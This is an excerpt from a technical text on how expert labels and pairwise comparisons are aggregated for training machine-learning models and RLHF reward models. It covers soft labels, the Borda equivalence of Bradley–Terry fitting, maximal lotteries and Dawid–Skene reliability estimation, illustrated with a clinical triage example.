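Majority labels can also differ from those of every expert who contributed to them. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2023), cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. Some projects use agreement with the majority to decide whose labels count. *Personalized Scorer Modeling* (2026) describes a sleep dataset with five scorers, where the rule for producing the final labels leaves out the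 scorer who agreed with the majority least often. That scorer agreed 84% of the time, and the next lowest agreed 87% of the time. Methods for learning reliability try to determine whether such a gap reflects lower skill.

### Pooling every label without a vote

A practitioner might hope to avoid choosing an aggregation rule by putting every expert's label into the training data as a separate example. The loss function then does the aggregating. For a case with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training pushes the model's output $f$ towards the value that makes the total loss $\sum_j \ell(y_j, f)$ smallest, and this value depends on $\ell$. Here is what happens when three experts rate a response 1, 1 and 5:

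| Loss on one label | Output with the smallest total loss | Result for 1, 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, $(y - f)^2$ | The mean | 2.33 |
| Absolute, $\lvert y - f \rvert$ | The median | 1 |
| Cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$ | The share of experts behind each answer | 2/3 on "1", 1/3 on "5" |

For squared loss, setting the derivative $\sum_j 2(f - y_j)$ to zero gives the mean. For absolute loss, raising $f$ slightly adds to the loss for every rating below it and subtracts the same amount for every rating above it, so the total is smallest at the median rating. The total absolute loss is 4 for an output of 1 and 5.33 for an output of 2.33. The total squared losses are 16 and 10.67, so the order reverses.

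The cross-entropy result applies when the model gives a probability $p_k$ to each answer $k$. If $s_k$ is the share of experts who chose that answer, the average loss splits into two parts, as Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, set out:

$$-\sum_k s_k \log p_k = H(s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s \,\|\, p)$$

$H(s)$ depends only on the experts, so training cannot change it. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the experts' shares and is zero only when the two are equal.

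These differences matter if 1 means "harmless" and 5 means "could get someone killed". The mean describes a mildly worrying response, which none of the experts saw. The median drops the warning, and would be the same if the third expert had given a 2 instead of a 5. Cross-entropy keeps the warning as a one-in-three probability but treats the ratings as unrelated categories, so a 5 is no further from a 1 than a 2 is.

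### When some experts label more cases

Experts rarely all label the same number of cases. Suppose an emergency physician labels 1,000 messages about swelling in one leg, all as emergencies, and a family doctor labels 100 similar messages, all as needing a visit within 48 hours. If the model can't tell the two sets of messages apart, training with cross-entropy will give "emergency" a probability of 1,000/1,100, or 91%. The emergency physician has ten times the family doctor's weight because she had time to label more messages.

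To give the doctors equal weight, the practitioner can divide each one's total loss by the number of cases that doctor labelled:

$$\sum_j \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{i \in N_j} \ell(y_{ij}, f(x_i))$$

Here $N_j$ is the set of cases that expert $j$ labelled, and $n_j$ is its size. The probability of "emergency" falls to 50%. But each of the family doctor's labels now counts ten times as much as one of the emergency physician's, so a mistake by him has ten times the effect. She could instead average the labels within each case, so that every case counts once, however many experts reviewed it. An expert who reviews more cases would still have more influence.

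Counting a missing label as a "no" can understate the share of experts who flagged a risk. If only two of three experts reviewed a message and both flagged a risk, the share is 100%, but counting the third expert's blank as a "no" would make it 67%. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) avoids this by dividing only by the number of annotators who contributed. For its single-answer targets, it counts an emotion as present if any annotator selected it. Applied to safety warnings, that rule would let any one expert add a warning that the others could not remove.

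### What soft labels keep and lose

A *soft label* is a training target that records the share of experts who chose each answer. For the calf message, it would be 0.2 for monitoring at home, 0.4 for a visit within 48 hours and 0.4 for the emergency department. With cross-entropy, training on this target is equivalent to training on all five labels with equal weight. Soft labeling is therefore also an aggregation rule. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), an overview based on voting theory, lists it beside majority voting as a way to resolve disagreement into one target.

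Soft labels preserve the share of annotators who chose each answer. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that agreement by two of three annotators is critically different information from agreement by all three, but a majority vote gives both cases the same label. A model trained on majority-vote labels will tend to be too confident on divided cases, and testing it against labels made the same way won't reveal the overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) explains that when annotators really disagree, the voted label systematically overstates the probability of the majority's answer.

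Soft labels don't record which experts disagreed. Suppose three experts split two to one on each of 100 cases. On one panel the same expert dissents every time, and on another the dissenter varies at random. The first panel probably has a dispute over standards, or one expert with a firm misconception, while the second probably has three experts who make occasional mistakes. If both panels split the same way on the same cases, they produce the same soft labels and therefore the same updated model.

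Whether the vote share is the right training target depends on why the experts disagree. Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the model should learn their distribution of answers. When the disagreement comes from error, the vote share is usually not the right target. For example, five independent experts might each be right 70% of the time when choosing between two answers that were equally likely beforehand. If they split four to one, the odds in favour of the majority's answer are $(0.7/0.3)^3$, or about 12.7 to 1, so it has a 93% chance of being right. The soft label gives it only 80%, which is too low.

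Small panels can also miss disagreement. If a fifth of all qualified surgeons would reject a diagnosis, three surgeons picked at random will all accept it 51% of the time, and the soft label will then show no disagreement. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared soft labels with a method that picks one annotator's vote per image at random in each round of training. The two methods have the same expected loss, but on a set of everyday images, training on individual votes did better when each image had only a few votes and about equally well when the full set was available.

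### Experiments with experts' labels

*Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison using specialists. Fifty-four pathologists from ten countries contributed to its dataset of 1,015 tissue images. Three pathologists independently outlined regions in each image and described each region, using terms such as "poorly formed glands". Each description belongs to one of three Gleason patterns, which indicate how aggressive the cancer looks.

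The pathologists mostly agreed on the patterns, and 97.5% of the annotated pixels had a clear majority. When the researchers trained models on the patterns directly, soft and majority labels did about equally well. The pathologists agreed less on the descriptions, and 13.6% of pixels had no majority, so the researchers had to exclude those pixels when training on majority labels. They trained models on the descriptions, using the same loss function for both kinds of label, and translated the predictions back into patterns. Averaged over the patterns, the soft-label models scored 0.625 and the majority-label models 0.168, where 1 means that the predicted and labelled regions overlap perfectly.

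Much of this gap comes from the rarest descriptions. For four of them, between 88% and 95% of the marked pixels were marked by only one pathologist, so voting removed nearly all the examples. Mittmann and colleagues attribute the gap to both the excluded pixels and the noise in the remaining majority labels, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. A similar gain is unlikely on a panel that mostly agrees.

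Soft labels did not fully preserve the minority's findings either. Pathologists must look for comedonecrosis, a pattern of dead tumour tissue, when they assess risk. The final models gave it some probability but consistently ranked it second or lower, so a display that shows only the most likely description would leave it out.

In *Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression*, Matton, Balaji and colleagues (2025) found a smaller benefit from soft labels, which improved the model's calibration but not its accuracy. Three laryngeal surgeons independently rated damage to the vocal folds in 151 of 214 images and agreed unanimously on 49%. A standard classifier matched the surgeons' most common rating 74% of the time after training on majority labels and 72% after training on soft labels, a difference well within the variation between test runs. But its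 calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.17 to 0.10 with soft labels.

This improvement seems to come from the surgeons' actual disagreements. When Matton and colleagues instead spread each majority label artificially over neighbouring grades of severity, the calibration error was 0.20 or 0.26, depending on the formula. Because they measured accuracy for this purpose against the share of surgeons who gave each answer, the result shows that the model could predict how strongly these surgeons would back an answer, not that it could judge how severe the damage is. The dataset is small, though a preliminary analysis with ratings from three more surgeons gave similar results.

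### Experiments with other annotators

Studies with non-experts are larger and mostly have similar results. Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on judgments about logical inference, politeness and ambiguous photographs. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on inference and made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two. On all three, they also brought the models' predictions closer to the share of annotators who chose each label. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in Kullback–Leibler divergence of 32%, but their results average about 20%, and the reduction was 32% only for the photographs.

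Some of the gains reported for soft labels may come from correcting the labels rather than softening them. When a panel reviews data that had one label per case, it also corrects old mistakes. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects by collecting about six new judgments per image on two sets of digits. In the set of artificially generated, ambiguous digits, the new majority differed from the original label about a third of the time. On digits that annotators agreed about, correcting the labels raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points, and softening them added another 4 to 7. On disputed digits, correction added 1 to 4 points and softening another 4 to 6. They warn against assuming that these results apply to specialised fields such as medical imaging.

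A practitioner should therefore compare soft labels with a majority vote by the same panel, not with her earlier labels, and keep everything else the same. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, the share of implicit arguments that a model found rose from 61% to 71% when it was trained on soft labels, but the training objective also changed, so the gain may not come from the annotators' disagreement alone.

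*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic comments, gives the clearest evidence that soft labels can have a drawback. They improved the models' match with annotators on contested comments but worsened it on unanimous ones. The models also marked more comments as contested than the annotators had, and were only slightly better than a word-frequency baseline at ranking comments by how likely people were to dispute them. In a medical model, lower confidence on cases where every clinician agrees could be a serious problem, so the practitioner should report results on unanimous and divided cases separately.

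### The perspectivist position

Cabitza and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating disagreement as a defect to remove. They call this position *perspectivism* and distinguish two forms. Under weak perspectivism, researchers collect many judgments per case but may still reduce them to one label by vote or discussion. Under strong perspectivism, researchers keep all the judgments through training and testing.

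One of their reasons is fairness. A model trained on majority labels gives every user the majority's view as seemingly objective advice. Keeping the individual labels preserves minority views, including those of people who might be too intimidated to speak up in a meeting. Another of their reasons is that individual labels contain information about borderline cases that a decision-maker could use. They apply both arguments to medicine as well as to matters of taste.

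They also acknowledge that strong perspectivism needs several raters per case and often purpose-built training methods, and that it makes testing harder because there is no single answer to score against. They suggest at least 12 raters for a yes-or-no question to get a statistically significant majority, but few projects could afford that many specialists. They leave open how to tell subjective differences from errors. Without a way to do so, keeping every label means keeping wrong ones too, such as the label from the clinician who missed the words about the flight.

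The main objection is that a deployed model must still act. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) includes a model with a separate output for each of 106 annotators of hateful and offensive posts. A moderator using it would have up to 106 predictions about one post and would still have to decide whether to remove it. The patient with the sore calf also needs to know whether to go to the emergency department tonight. Cabitza and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that a system may have to give one label, but hold that several judgments are worth collecting even then.

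This objection doesn't justify discarding the disagreement before training, because a model that has learned the split lets the practitioner choose the action separately. She could recommend the emergency department whenever the model predicts that at least a third of clinicians would, which would send the patient there tonight. Or she could pass divided cases to a clinician, although the answer would then depend on who was on duty. In the vocal fold study, the best soft-label model made the fewest errors when it could leave many of the uncertain images to a specialist, but a model trained on majority labels did better when it had to classify nearly all of them.

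The predicted split estimates how clinicians would divide over a case, not the patient's medical risk. A value of 0.4 for "emergency department" means that two clinicians in five would send the patient there, though all five might put the chance of a clot at one in twenty. The practitioner should also keep the original table of labels with each expert's name, because she can compute a vote, a mean or a soft label from it at any time but can't tell from any of these which expert kept dissenting.

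## Combining comparisons in one reward model

A practitioner can also show an expert two outputs and ask which is better, instead of asking for a label. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) note in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that people find this easier than ranking many outputs or writing an ideal answer. Chatbot developers use such comparisons in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores each output, and then train the chatbot further to favour outputs with high scores.

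The reward model gives each output only one score, so it can't match every expert's preferences when they disagree. Under ideal conditions, it ranks outputs in exactly the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, even though the training code contains no explicit voting rule.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that an expert prefers output $y$ to output $z$ depends only on the difference between their scores, $r(y)$ and $r(z)$:

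$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma(r(y) - r(z)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}$$

With equal scores the chance is 50%. With a gap of 1 it is 73%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(w,\, l)} \log \sigma(r(w) - r(l))$$

Each pair $(w, l)$ is one comparison, in which an expert preferred $w$ to $l$. A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the reward model scores $w$ one point higher than $l$, and 1.31 if it scores $w$ one point lower. This loss counts every comparison equally, though some versions add a parameter for how much to trust each expert.

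*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the formula as a useful approximation that often works well. The formula assumes that all experts share one set of scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that this makes annotators interchangeable and treats their conflicts as noise around a common truth. When clinicians apply different standards, the assumption fails, but training still produces a set of scores with no sign of the problem.

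### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose five clinicians compare three replies to the patient with the sore calf. Reply A sends her to the emergency department now, B tells her to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and C tells her to rest the leg at home and monitor it. Three cautious clinicians rank the replies A, B, C. The other two rank them B, C, A because they think the emergency department is the worst option. The *Borda score* of a reply is the share of clinicians who prefer it to another reply, averaged over the other replies.

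| Reply | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: emergency department now | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B: doctor within 48 hours | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C: rest at home | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

Reply A beats each rival by three votes to two, but B has the highest Borda score because all five clinicians prefer it to C. The fitted scores also put B first if every clinician judges every pair and each reply can take any score.

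The proof starts with one pair. Write $P$ for the share of experts who prefer $y$ to $z$, and $d$ for $r(y) - r(z)$. The pair's average contribution to the loss is

$$-P \log \sigma(d) - (1 - P) \log(1 - \sigma(d))$$

The derivative of $\log \sigma(d)$ is $1 - \sigma(d)$, and the derivative of $\log(1 - \sigma(d))$ is $-\sigma(d)$. Raising $r(y)$ slightly therefore changes the contribution at the rate

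$$-P(1 - \sigma(d)) + (1 - P)\,\sigma(d) = \sigma(d) - P$$

which is the share that the model predicts minus the share that the experts gave. Where the loss is smallest, these differences sum to zero over all of $y$'s rivals:

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma(r(y) - r(z)) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

The right-hand side is $y$'s Borda score times the number of rivals. The fit must therefore match each output's average, though it may get individual pairs wrong.

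Adding one half to both sides counts $y$ as having tied with itself. The left-hand side then becomes $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)$ is the sum of $\sigma(t - r(z))$ over all outputs $z$, so $f$ is the same function for every $y$. Since $f(t)$ increases with $t$, one output has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

For the panel, the fitted scores are about 0.62 for B, 0.31 for A and −0.93 for C. The model predicts that 58% of clinicians prefer B to A, but only 40% do, and that 82% prefer B to C, but all of them do. The errors cancel, so B's average is still 0.7.

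If the practitioner removes C, A beats B by three votes to two, even though no clinician has changed their mind and C was nobody's first choice. Whether the patient goes to the emergency department tonight therefore depends on whether the comparisons include C.

Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) apply the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They show that it holds no matter what causes the disagreement, and that the usual penalty on very large scores does not change the order.

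Dai and Fleisig (2024) explain in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that real projects depart from the ideal conditions. Voters in an election can usually judge every candidate, but each expert in RLHF sees only a small part of the outputs, and the reward model must also score outputs that nobody has compared. If some rivals appear in more comparisons than others, they count for more in the average.

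Halpern and colleagues say that Borda favours broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority, and that critics think it rewards bland answers. On this panel, B is the reply that nobody ranks last.

Later training can turn a small lead into a large one. In the usual form of RLHF, a penalty keeps the updated model close to the current one. The optimal updated model multiplies the current probability of each output $y$ by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the output's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger $\beta$ gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty. If the current model gives A and B equal probability, the updated model makes B 1.4 times as likely as A when $\beta$ is 1, and 21 times as likely when $\beta$ is 10.

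*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it still has the same aggregation problem, because it replaces the explicit scores with implicit ones and includes no theory of whose preferences count.

Borda also gives experts a reason to misreport their views. If two of the three cautious clinicians claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.5 and A would win. Dai and Fleisig consider this less of a concern when there are very many outputs. Misreporting is a bigger risk on a small panel that keeps comparing the same few kinds of reply.

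### Taking the majority on each pair first

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects have several experts judge the same pair and keep only the majority's verdict, treating the size of the majority as noise.

On the calf panel, the majority labels are "A beats B", "A beats C" and "B beats C". A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so a reward model fitted to these labels puts A first. (The fit needs the penalty on large scores here, because otherwise widening the gaps between scores would always reduce the loss.) Ranking outputs by the number of majority contests they win is called *Copeland's rule*. An output that beats every rival by majority is a *Condorcet winner*, and if there is one, Copeland's rule always picks it.

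A step that looks like data cleaning has therefore changed the advice from B to A. It has also hidden the minority view of the two clinicians who rank A last, as a majority vote on single labels would.

The change can occur even when only part of the panel judges each pair. If three clinicians chosen at random judge each pair, seven of the ten possible trios have a majority for A over B. Over many messages that divide the panel in this way, A's average score is 0.70 and B's is 0.65, so A wins. A practitioner who raises the number of reviewers per pair from one to three just to get cleaner data may reverse the result.

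### Near-duplicate outputs

A language model usually writes the candidate replies, and it tends to give a few answers in many different wordings. These *near-duplicates* can also change the result. Suppose the calf model words reply A in four ways, and the clinicians choose at random when comparing two wordings of A. B is now compared with four versions of A and only one of C, so its Borda score falls from 0.7 to 0.52. Each version of A scores 0.54, so A wins. Extra wordings of C would instead raise B's score, because all five clinicians prefer B to each of them.

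Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-duplicate outputs can change the result of standard reward learning, and they propose a correction that gives less weight to outputs with close neighbours. Each output's weight is the share of the space of possible outputs that lies nearest to it. If the four wordings of A share the weight that a single wording would have, B leads again.

They tested the correction on answers to a single prompt, using language models rather than human experts to write and annotate the answers. Adding near-duplicates changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones, which is consistent with the theory.

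The correction also needs a measure of similarity. Two medical replies can differ by one word, "tonight" or "tomorrow", and give very different advice, but a measure of general textual resemblance might treat them as duplicates. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method replaces the task of finding duplicates with that of specifying when two responses count as close.

The weighting also doesn't settle whether C belongs in the comparisons, because C gives different advice from both A and B. Arrow's theorem, from voting theory, implies that any ranking rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator will sometimes make the order of two options depend on a third. Before anyone knows which kind of advice will win, the practitioner can at least agree with the panel on which kinds to compare.

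### When the reward model overrules a unanimous panel

If a reward model can give each output any score, the fitted model always ranks $y$ above $z$ when every expert prefers $y$ to $z$, because $y$ then does at least as well as $z$ against every other output and has the higher Borda score. Real reward models don't guarantee this, because they calculate scores from features of the text, and adjusting the score of one output also changes the scores of others.

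A reward model trained on several comparisons can contradict a preference that every expert shares. For example, a simple model might score a reply by multiplying its number of sentences by a weight $\theta$. In one comparison, the replies differ by one sentence and all five clinicians prefer the shorter one. In a second, the replies differ by five sentences and four of the five clinicians prefer the longer one. The loss is smallest when $\theta$ is about 0.16, so the model scores the longer reply higher in both comparisons, although no clinician preferred it in the first. The second comparison has more influence because a change in $\theta$ changes the difference between its two scores five times as much.

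Serious reward models don't rely on length alone, but Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such reversals can occur in models that add up weighted features, under a broad family of loss functions that includes Bradley–Terry. Later work extended the result to richer models. These proofs show that the failure is possible but don't establish how common it is.

A practitioner can check whether the trained reward model respects unanimous preferences by holding out some pairs on which the panel agreed and counting how often the model reverses the panel's ranking. Dai and Fleisig suggest a stricter standard, under which unanimity must also hold for outputs that nobody compared and for experts who were not on the panel. A practitioner can only estimate whether a model meets this standard, by testing it with new outputs and new experts.

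### How strongly experts care

A comparison records which output an expert prefers but not by how much. The three clinicians who prefer A to B may think it is better by 1 point on some common scale of benefit, while the other two think B is better by 10 points, because a needless night in a crowded emergency department could harm a frail patient. B is then ahead by 3.4 points on average. If all five had seen a gap of only 1 point, their comparisons would have been the same, but A would have been ahead by 0.2 points on average.

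Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Training on the comparisons therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously hurts those who need the money.

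They prove that, in general, the practitioner can't tell from comparisons which output has the higher average benefit, no matter how many comparisons they collect. Procaccia and colleagues show that recovering the average scores can be impossible even with two annotators and two outputs. If the differences between experts are just random variation of the same kind for every output, the fitted scores normally put the outputs in the right order. Occasional slips might meet that condition, but a dispute about emergency departments does not, because it affects A much more than B or C.

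Halpern and colleagues bound the possible loss in terms of *distortion*. This is the largest ratio, among all cases compatible with the comparisons, of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit a method delivers. The bounds depend on $\eta$, which measures how reliably annotators choose the output they value more. For standard reward learning, without the penalty that keeps the model near its current version, the worst-case distortion is at least about $\eta$ and at most proportional to $\eta^2$. When each annotator contributes one anonymous comparison, no method can guarantee distortion below about $\eta/2$.

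Reliable annotators make the problem worse, because an expert who always chooses the same output might prefer it slightly or strongly. Occasional reversals would show that she sees little difference between the outputs.

Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to learn more about annotators' preferences, including collecting two comparisons from each annotator, asking for the best of three outputs, and recording how long people take to answer. Each method depends on assumptions about how people choose. A practitioner with a small panel can also ask whether the worse reply is harmful or just less good. Experts' ratings of how strongly they prefer a reply also need care, because some experts give extreme scores to everything, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

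They also tested comparisons that follow different criteria, as might happen if some specialists judged helpfulness and others judged safety. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half of the dataset's comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpfulness comparisons, 3.7% after training on the harmlessness comparisons, and 25.1% after training on both.

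They next trained a model that gives each output a range of possible scores, and ranked the outputs by a score near the bottom of the range. In the better of two versions, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. When they ranked the outputs without this caution, the same model's rate was 32.1%, worse than the standard model's. The improvement came from giving more weight to the least favourable judgments, a decision that a practitioner would have to justify to the panel.

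### Majority cycles and maximal lotteries

Sometimes no output beats all the others. This happens if one of the three cautious clinicians instead ranks the replies C, A, B. She might think that the leg probably needs only rest, but that if anyone is to examine it, the emergency department can do a scan at once. A now beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. The panel's majority preferences form a cycle even though each clinician's ranking is consistent.

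A reward model still ranks the replies because it gives each one a number. The Borda scores are 0.6 for B, 0.5 for A and 0.4 for C, so the model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to B. Copeland's rule ties all three, with one win each.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a different target. A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to the outputs so that, on average, no rival output would beat one drawn from the lottery. To find it, take the margin in each contest, which is the share of experts on the winning side minus the share on the losing side. The margins are 0.2 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. The lottery gives A a probability of 0.6, and B and C 0.2 each. Against B, for example, its average margin is

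$$0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0$$

The average margins against A and C are also zero. On the original panel, which had no cycle, the maximal lottery would choose A every time, because A was the Condorcet winner.

*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model towards such a lottery. It uses a model that predicts which of two outputs people prefer, without giving each output a score. Training compares the language model's outputs with those from its own successive versions, and aims for a mixture that no alternative would beat on average. According to Halpern and colleagues, this method attains the lowest possible worst-case distortion, about $\eta/2$. Exact duplicates don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-duplicates can.

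Under the lottery, of every five patients who send this message, on average three go to the emergency department, one sees a doctor within two days and one stays at home. A patient who asks twice may get opposite answers. This would be hard to defend in medicine or in deciding claims for public benefits, where people expect similar cases to be treated alike.

The practitioner can't solve this by always giving the most probable reply, A, because A loses to C by three votes to two and the lottery's guarantee no longer holds. She could instead use the spread of probabilities to find unresolved disputes and pass those cases to a clinician.

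### An early system that kept each person's model

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) used the Borda count explicitly. They built a separate model of each participant's preferences and counted the model's rankings as that participant's votes, an approach called *virtual democracy*. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to groups such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

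The researchers built 23 models, one each for three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting one couple as a single volunteer) and six donors. In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of their last donation. The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of these factors to each participant's answers, using a model closely related to the Bradley–Terry model.

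Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. When they saw both models, ten chose the one learned from their comparisons and five chose their own rules. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his rule because he believed policy should follow principles, not case-by-case decisions. His rule predicted 76% of his choices on new cases, while the learned model predicted 90%. A staff member found that her rule favoured poorer areas while her comparisons favoured short journeys, and she chose the learned model. The same person can therefore give different guidance depending on whether a practitioner asks for rules or comparisons.

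For each donation, every model ranks all eligible recipients. A recipient gets more points the higher a model ranks it, and the system adds up the points. Nearly all participants thought the groups should have unequal influence. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Lee and colleagues divided each group's votes equally among its members, so each staff member had about 15% of the votes and each donor had less than 2%.

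A dispatcher sees the twelve highest-ranked recipients and makes the final decision. Several participants asked to see each group's first choice as well, because it was often missing from the twelve. Such omissions are likely when a rule favours options that many people find acceptable.

The researchers tested the system on 1,760 past donations. It spread them more evenly than the dispatchers had, with a Gini index of 42 instead of 68, where 0 means that every recipient gets the same number. Choosing recipients at random gave an index of 32, so an even spread is not hard to achieve by itself. The system's result is more impressive because the median distance from donor to recipient was also shorter, at 5.5 miles compared with 6.15 under the dispatchers, and the food went to poorer areas.

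These results come from a simulation, and the system had not yet been deployed in the field when the paper appeared. The researchers compared the system with dispatchers and with random choice but not with another voting rule, so the test can't show how much the Borda count contributed. The people who eat the food did not take part, and staff from the recipient organisations represented them.

Virtual democracy has a practical advantage over a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons. Each expert has a separate model, so the practitioner can change the voting rule or the weights and see how the decisions change without consulting the panel again. But each expert has to make enough comparisons to train a model. The learned models predicted between 56% and 94% of participants' choices on new cases with only eight factors, and replies written in ordinary language vary in far more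 ways than food donations do.

*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* examines systems for assigning students to schools. It argues that participation based on individual preferences may hold back social justice, and calls for more expressive ways to take part. The objection in the title also applies to clinicians, since a clinician who thinks the calf model should first ask whether the patient is short of breath can't convey this by choosing among A, B and C.

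## Estimating how far to trust each expert

A majority vote, a soft label or an ordinary reward model usually gives every expert's answer the same weight. If some experts are right more often than others, the practitioner can do better with *reliability weights*, numbers that determine how much each expert's feedback counts. She can set them directly if she knows how accurate the experts are. Usually she doesn't, so many methods estimate an expert's reliability from how often that expert agrees with the rest of the panel.

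### Experts of known accuracy

Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first says that a patient has a blood clot, and the other two say that she doesn't. Both answers were equally likely beforehand, and the experts make their mistakes independently. Each expert's answer multiplies the odds of a clot by the chance of hearing that answer if there is a clot, divided by the chance of hearing it if there isn't:

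$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

Odds of 4 to 1 mean a probability of 0.8, so the practitioner should go against the majority.

Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted vote, in which an expert who is right with probability $p$ has a weight of $\log(p/(1-p))$. The first expert's weight is 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, so it would take six experts like them to outvote her. An expert who is right half the time has a weight of zero. One who is right 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, because her "yes" is good evidence for "no". Liu and Etesami (2025) explain in *Online Mixture of Experts* that these weights are optimal for questions with two answers, but that the guarantee doesn't extend to questions with more than two.

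If the three experts had one vote each, their majority would be right 79% of the time, less often than the first expert alone. Liu and Etesami also study committees with equal votes and prove that the most accurate one always consists of the panel's best experts, down to some cut-off. In this example, that committee contains only the first expert.

### The Dawid–Skene method

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate experts' error rates without knowing any right answers. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. Their method starts with a guess at the right answers and uses it to estimate how often each expert makes each mistake. It then uses those rates to calculate the probable answers, as in the example above, and repeats the two steps.

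It describes each expert by a *confusion matrix*, whose entry $\theta^{(m)}_{kj}$ is the chance that expert $m$ answers $j$ when the right answer is $k$. This is more informative than a single accuracy figure, because an expert may rarely miss an emergency but often raise a false alarm. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives formulas for both steps. The first estimates the probability $p_i(k)$ that $k$ is the right answer to case $i$, where $z_{im}$ is expert $m$'s answer and $\pi_k$ is the share of all cases with answer $k$:

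$$p_i(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta^{(m)}_{k,\, z_{im}}$$

The second uses these probabilities to update the shares and the error rates, with $N$ as the number of cases:

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i p_i(k), \qquad \theta^{(m)}_{kj} = \frac{\sum_{i:\, z_{im} = j} p_i(k)}{\sum_i p_i(k)}$$

For example, three clinicians, Adams, Brown and Clark, mark each of 100 patient messages as "emergency" or "can wait":

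| Who answered "emergency" | Messages | Share of votes for "emergency" | Probability of "emergency" after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 30 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Adams and Brown | 2 | 67% | 95% |
| Adams and Clark | 2 | 67% | 69% |
| Brown and Clark | 2 | 67% | 69% |
| Adams only | 3 | 33% | 5% |
| Brown only | 3 | 33% | 5% |
| Clark only | 18 | 33% | 0.6% |
| Nobody | 40 | 0% | 0.01% |

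The method can start from the majority vote, which labels 36 messages as emergencies and 64 as able to wait. Measured against these labels, Adams and Brown each recognise 34 of the 36 emergencies (94%) and raise 3 false alarms on the other 64 messages (5%). Clark also recognises 34 but raises 18 false alarms (28%).

The method now recalculates the answers. For a message that only Clark marked, it compares

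$$0.36 \times 0.056 \times 0.056 \times 0.944 \approx 0.001 \quad \text{(emergency)}$$

$$0.64 \times 0.953 \times 0.953 \times 0.281 \approx 0.164 \quad \text{(can wait)}$$

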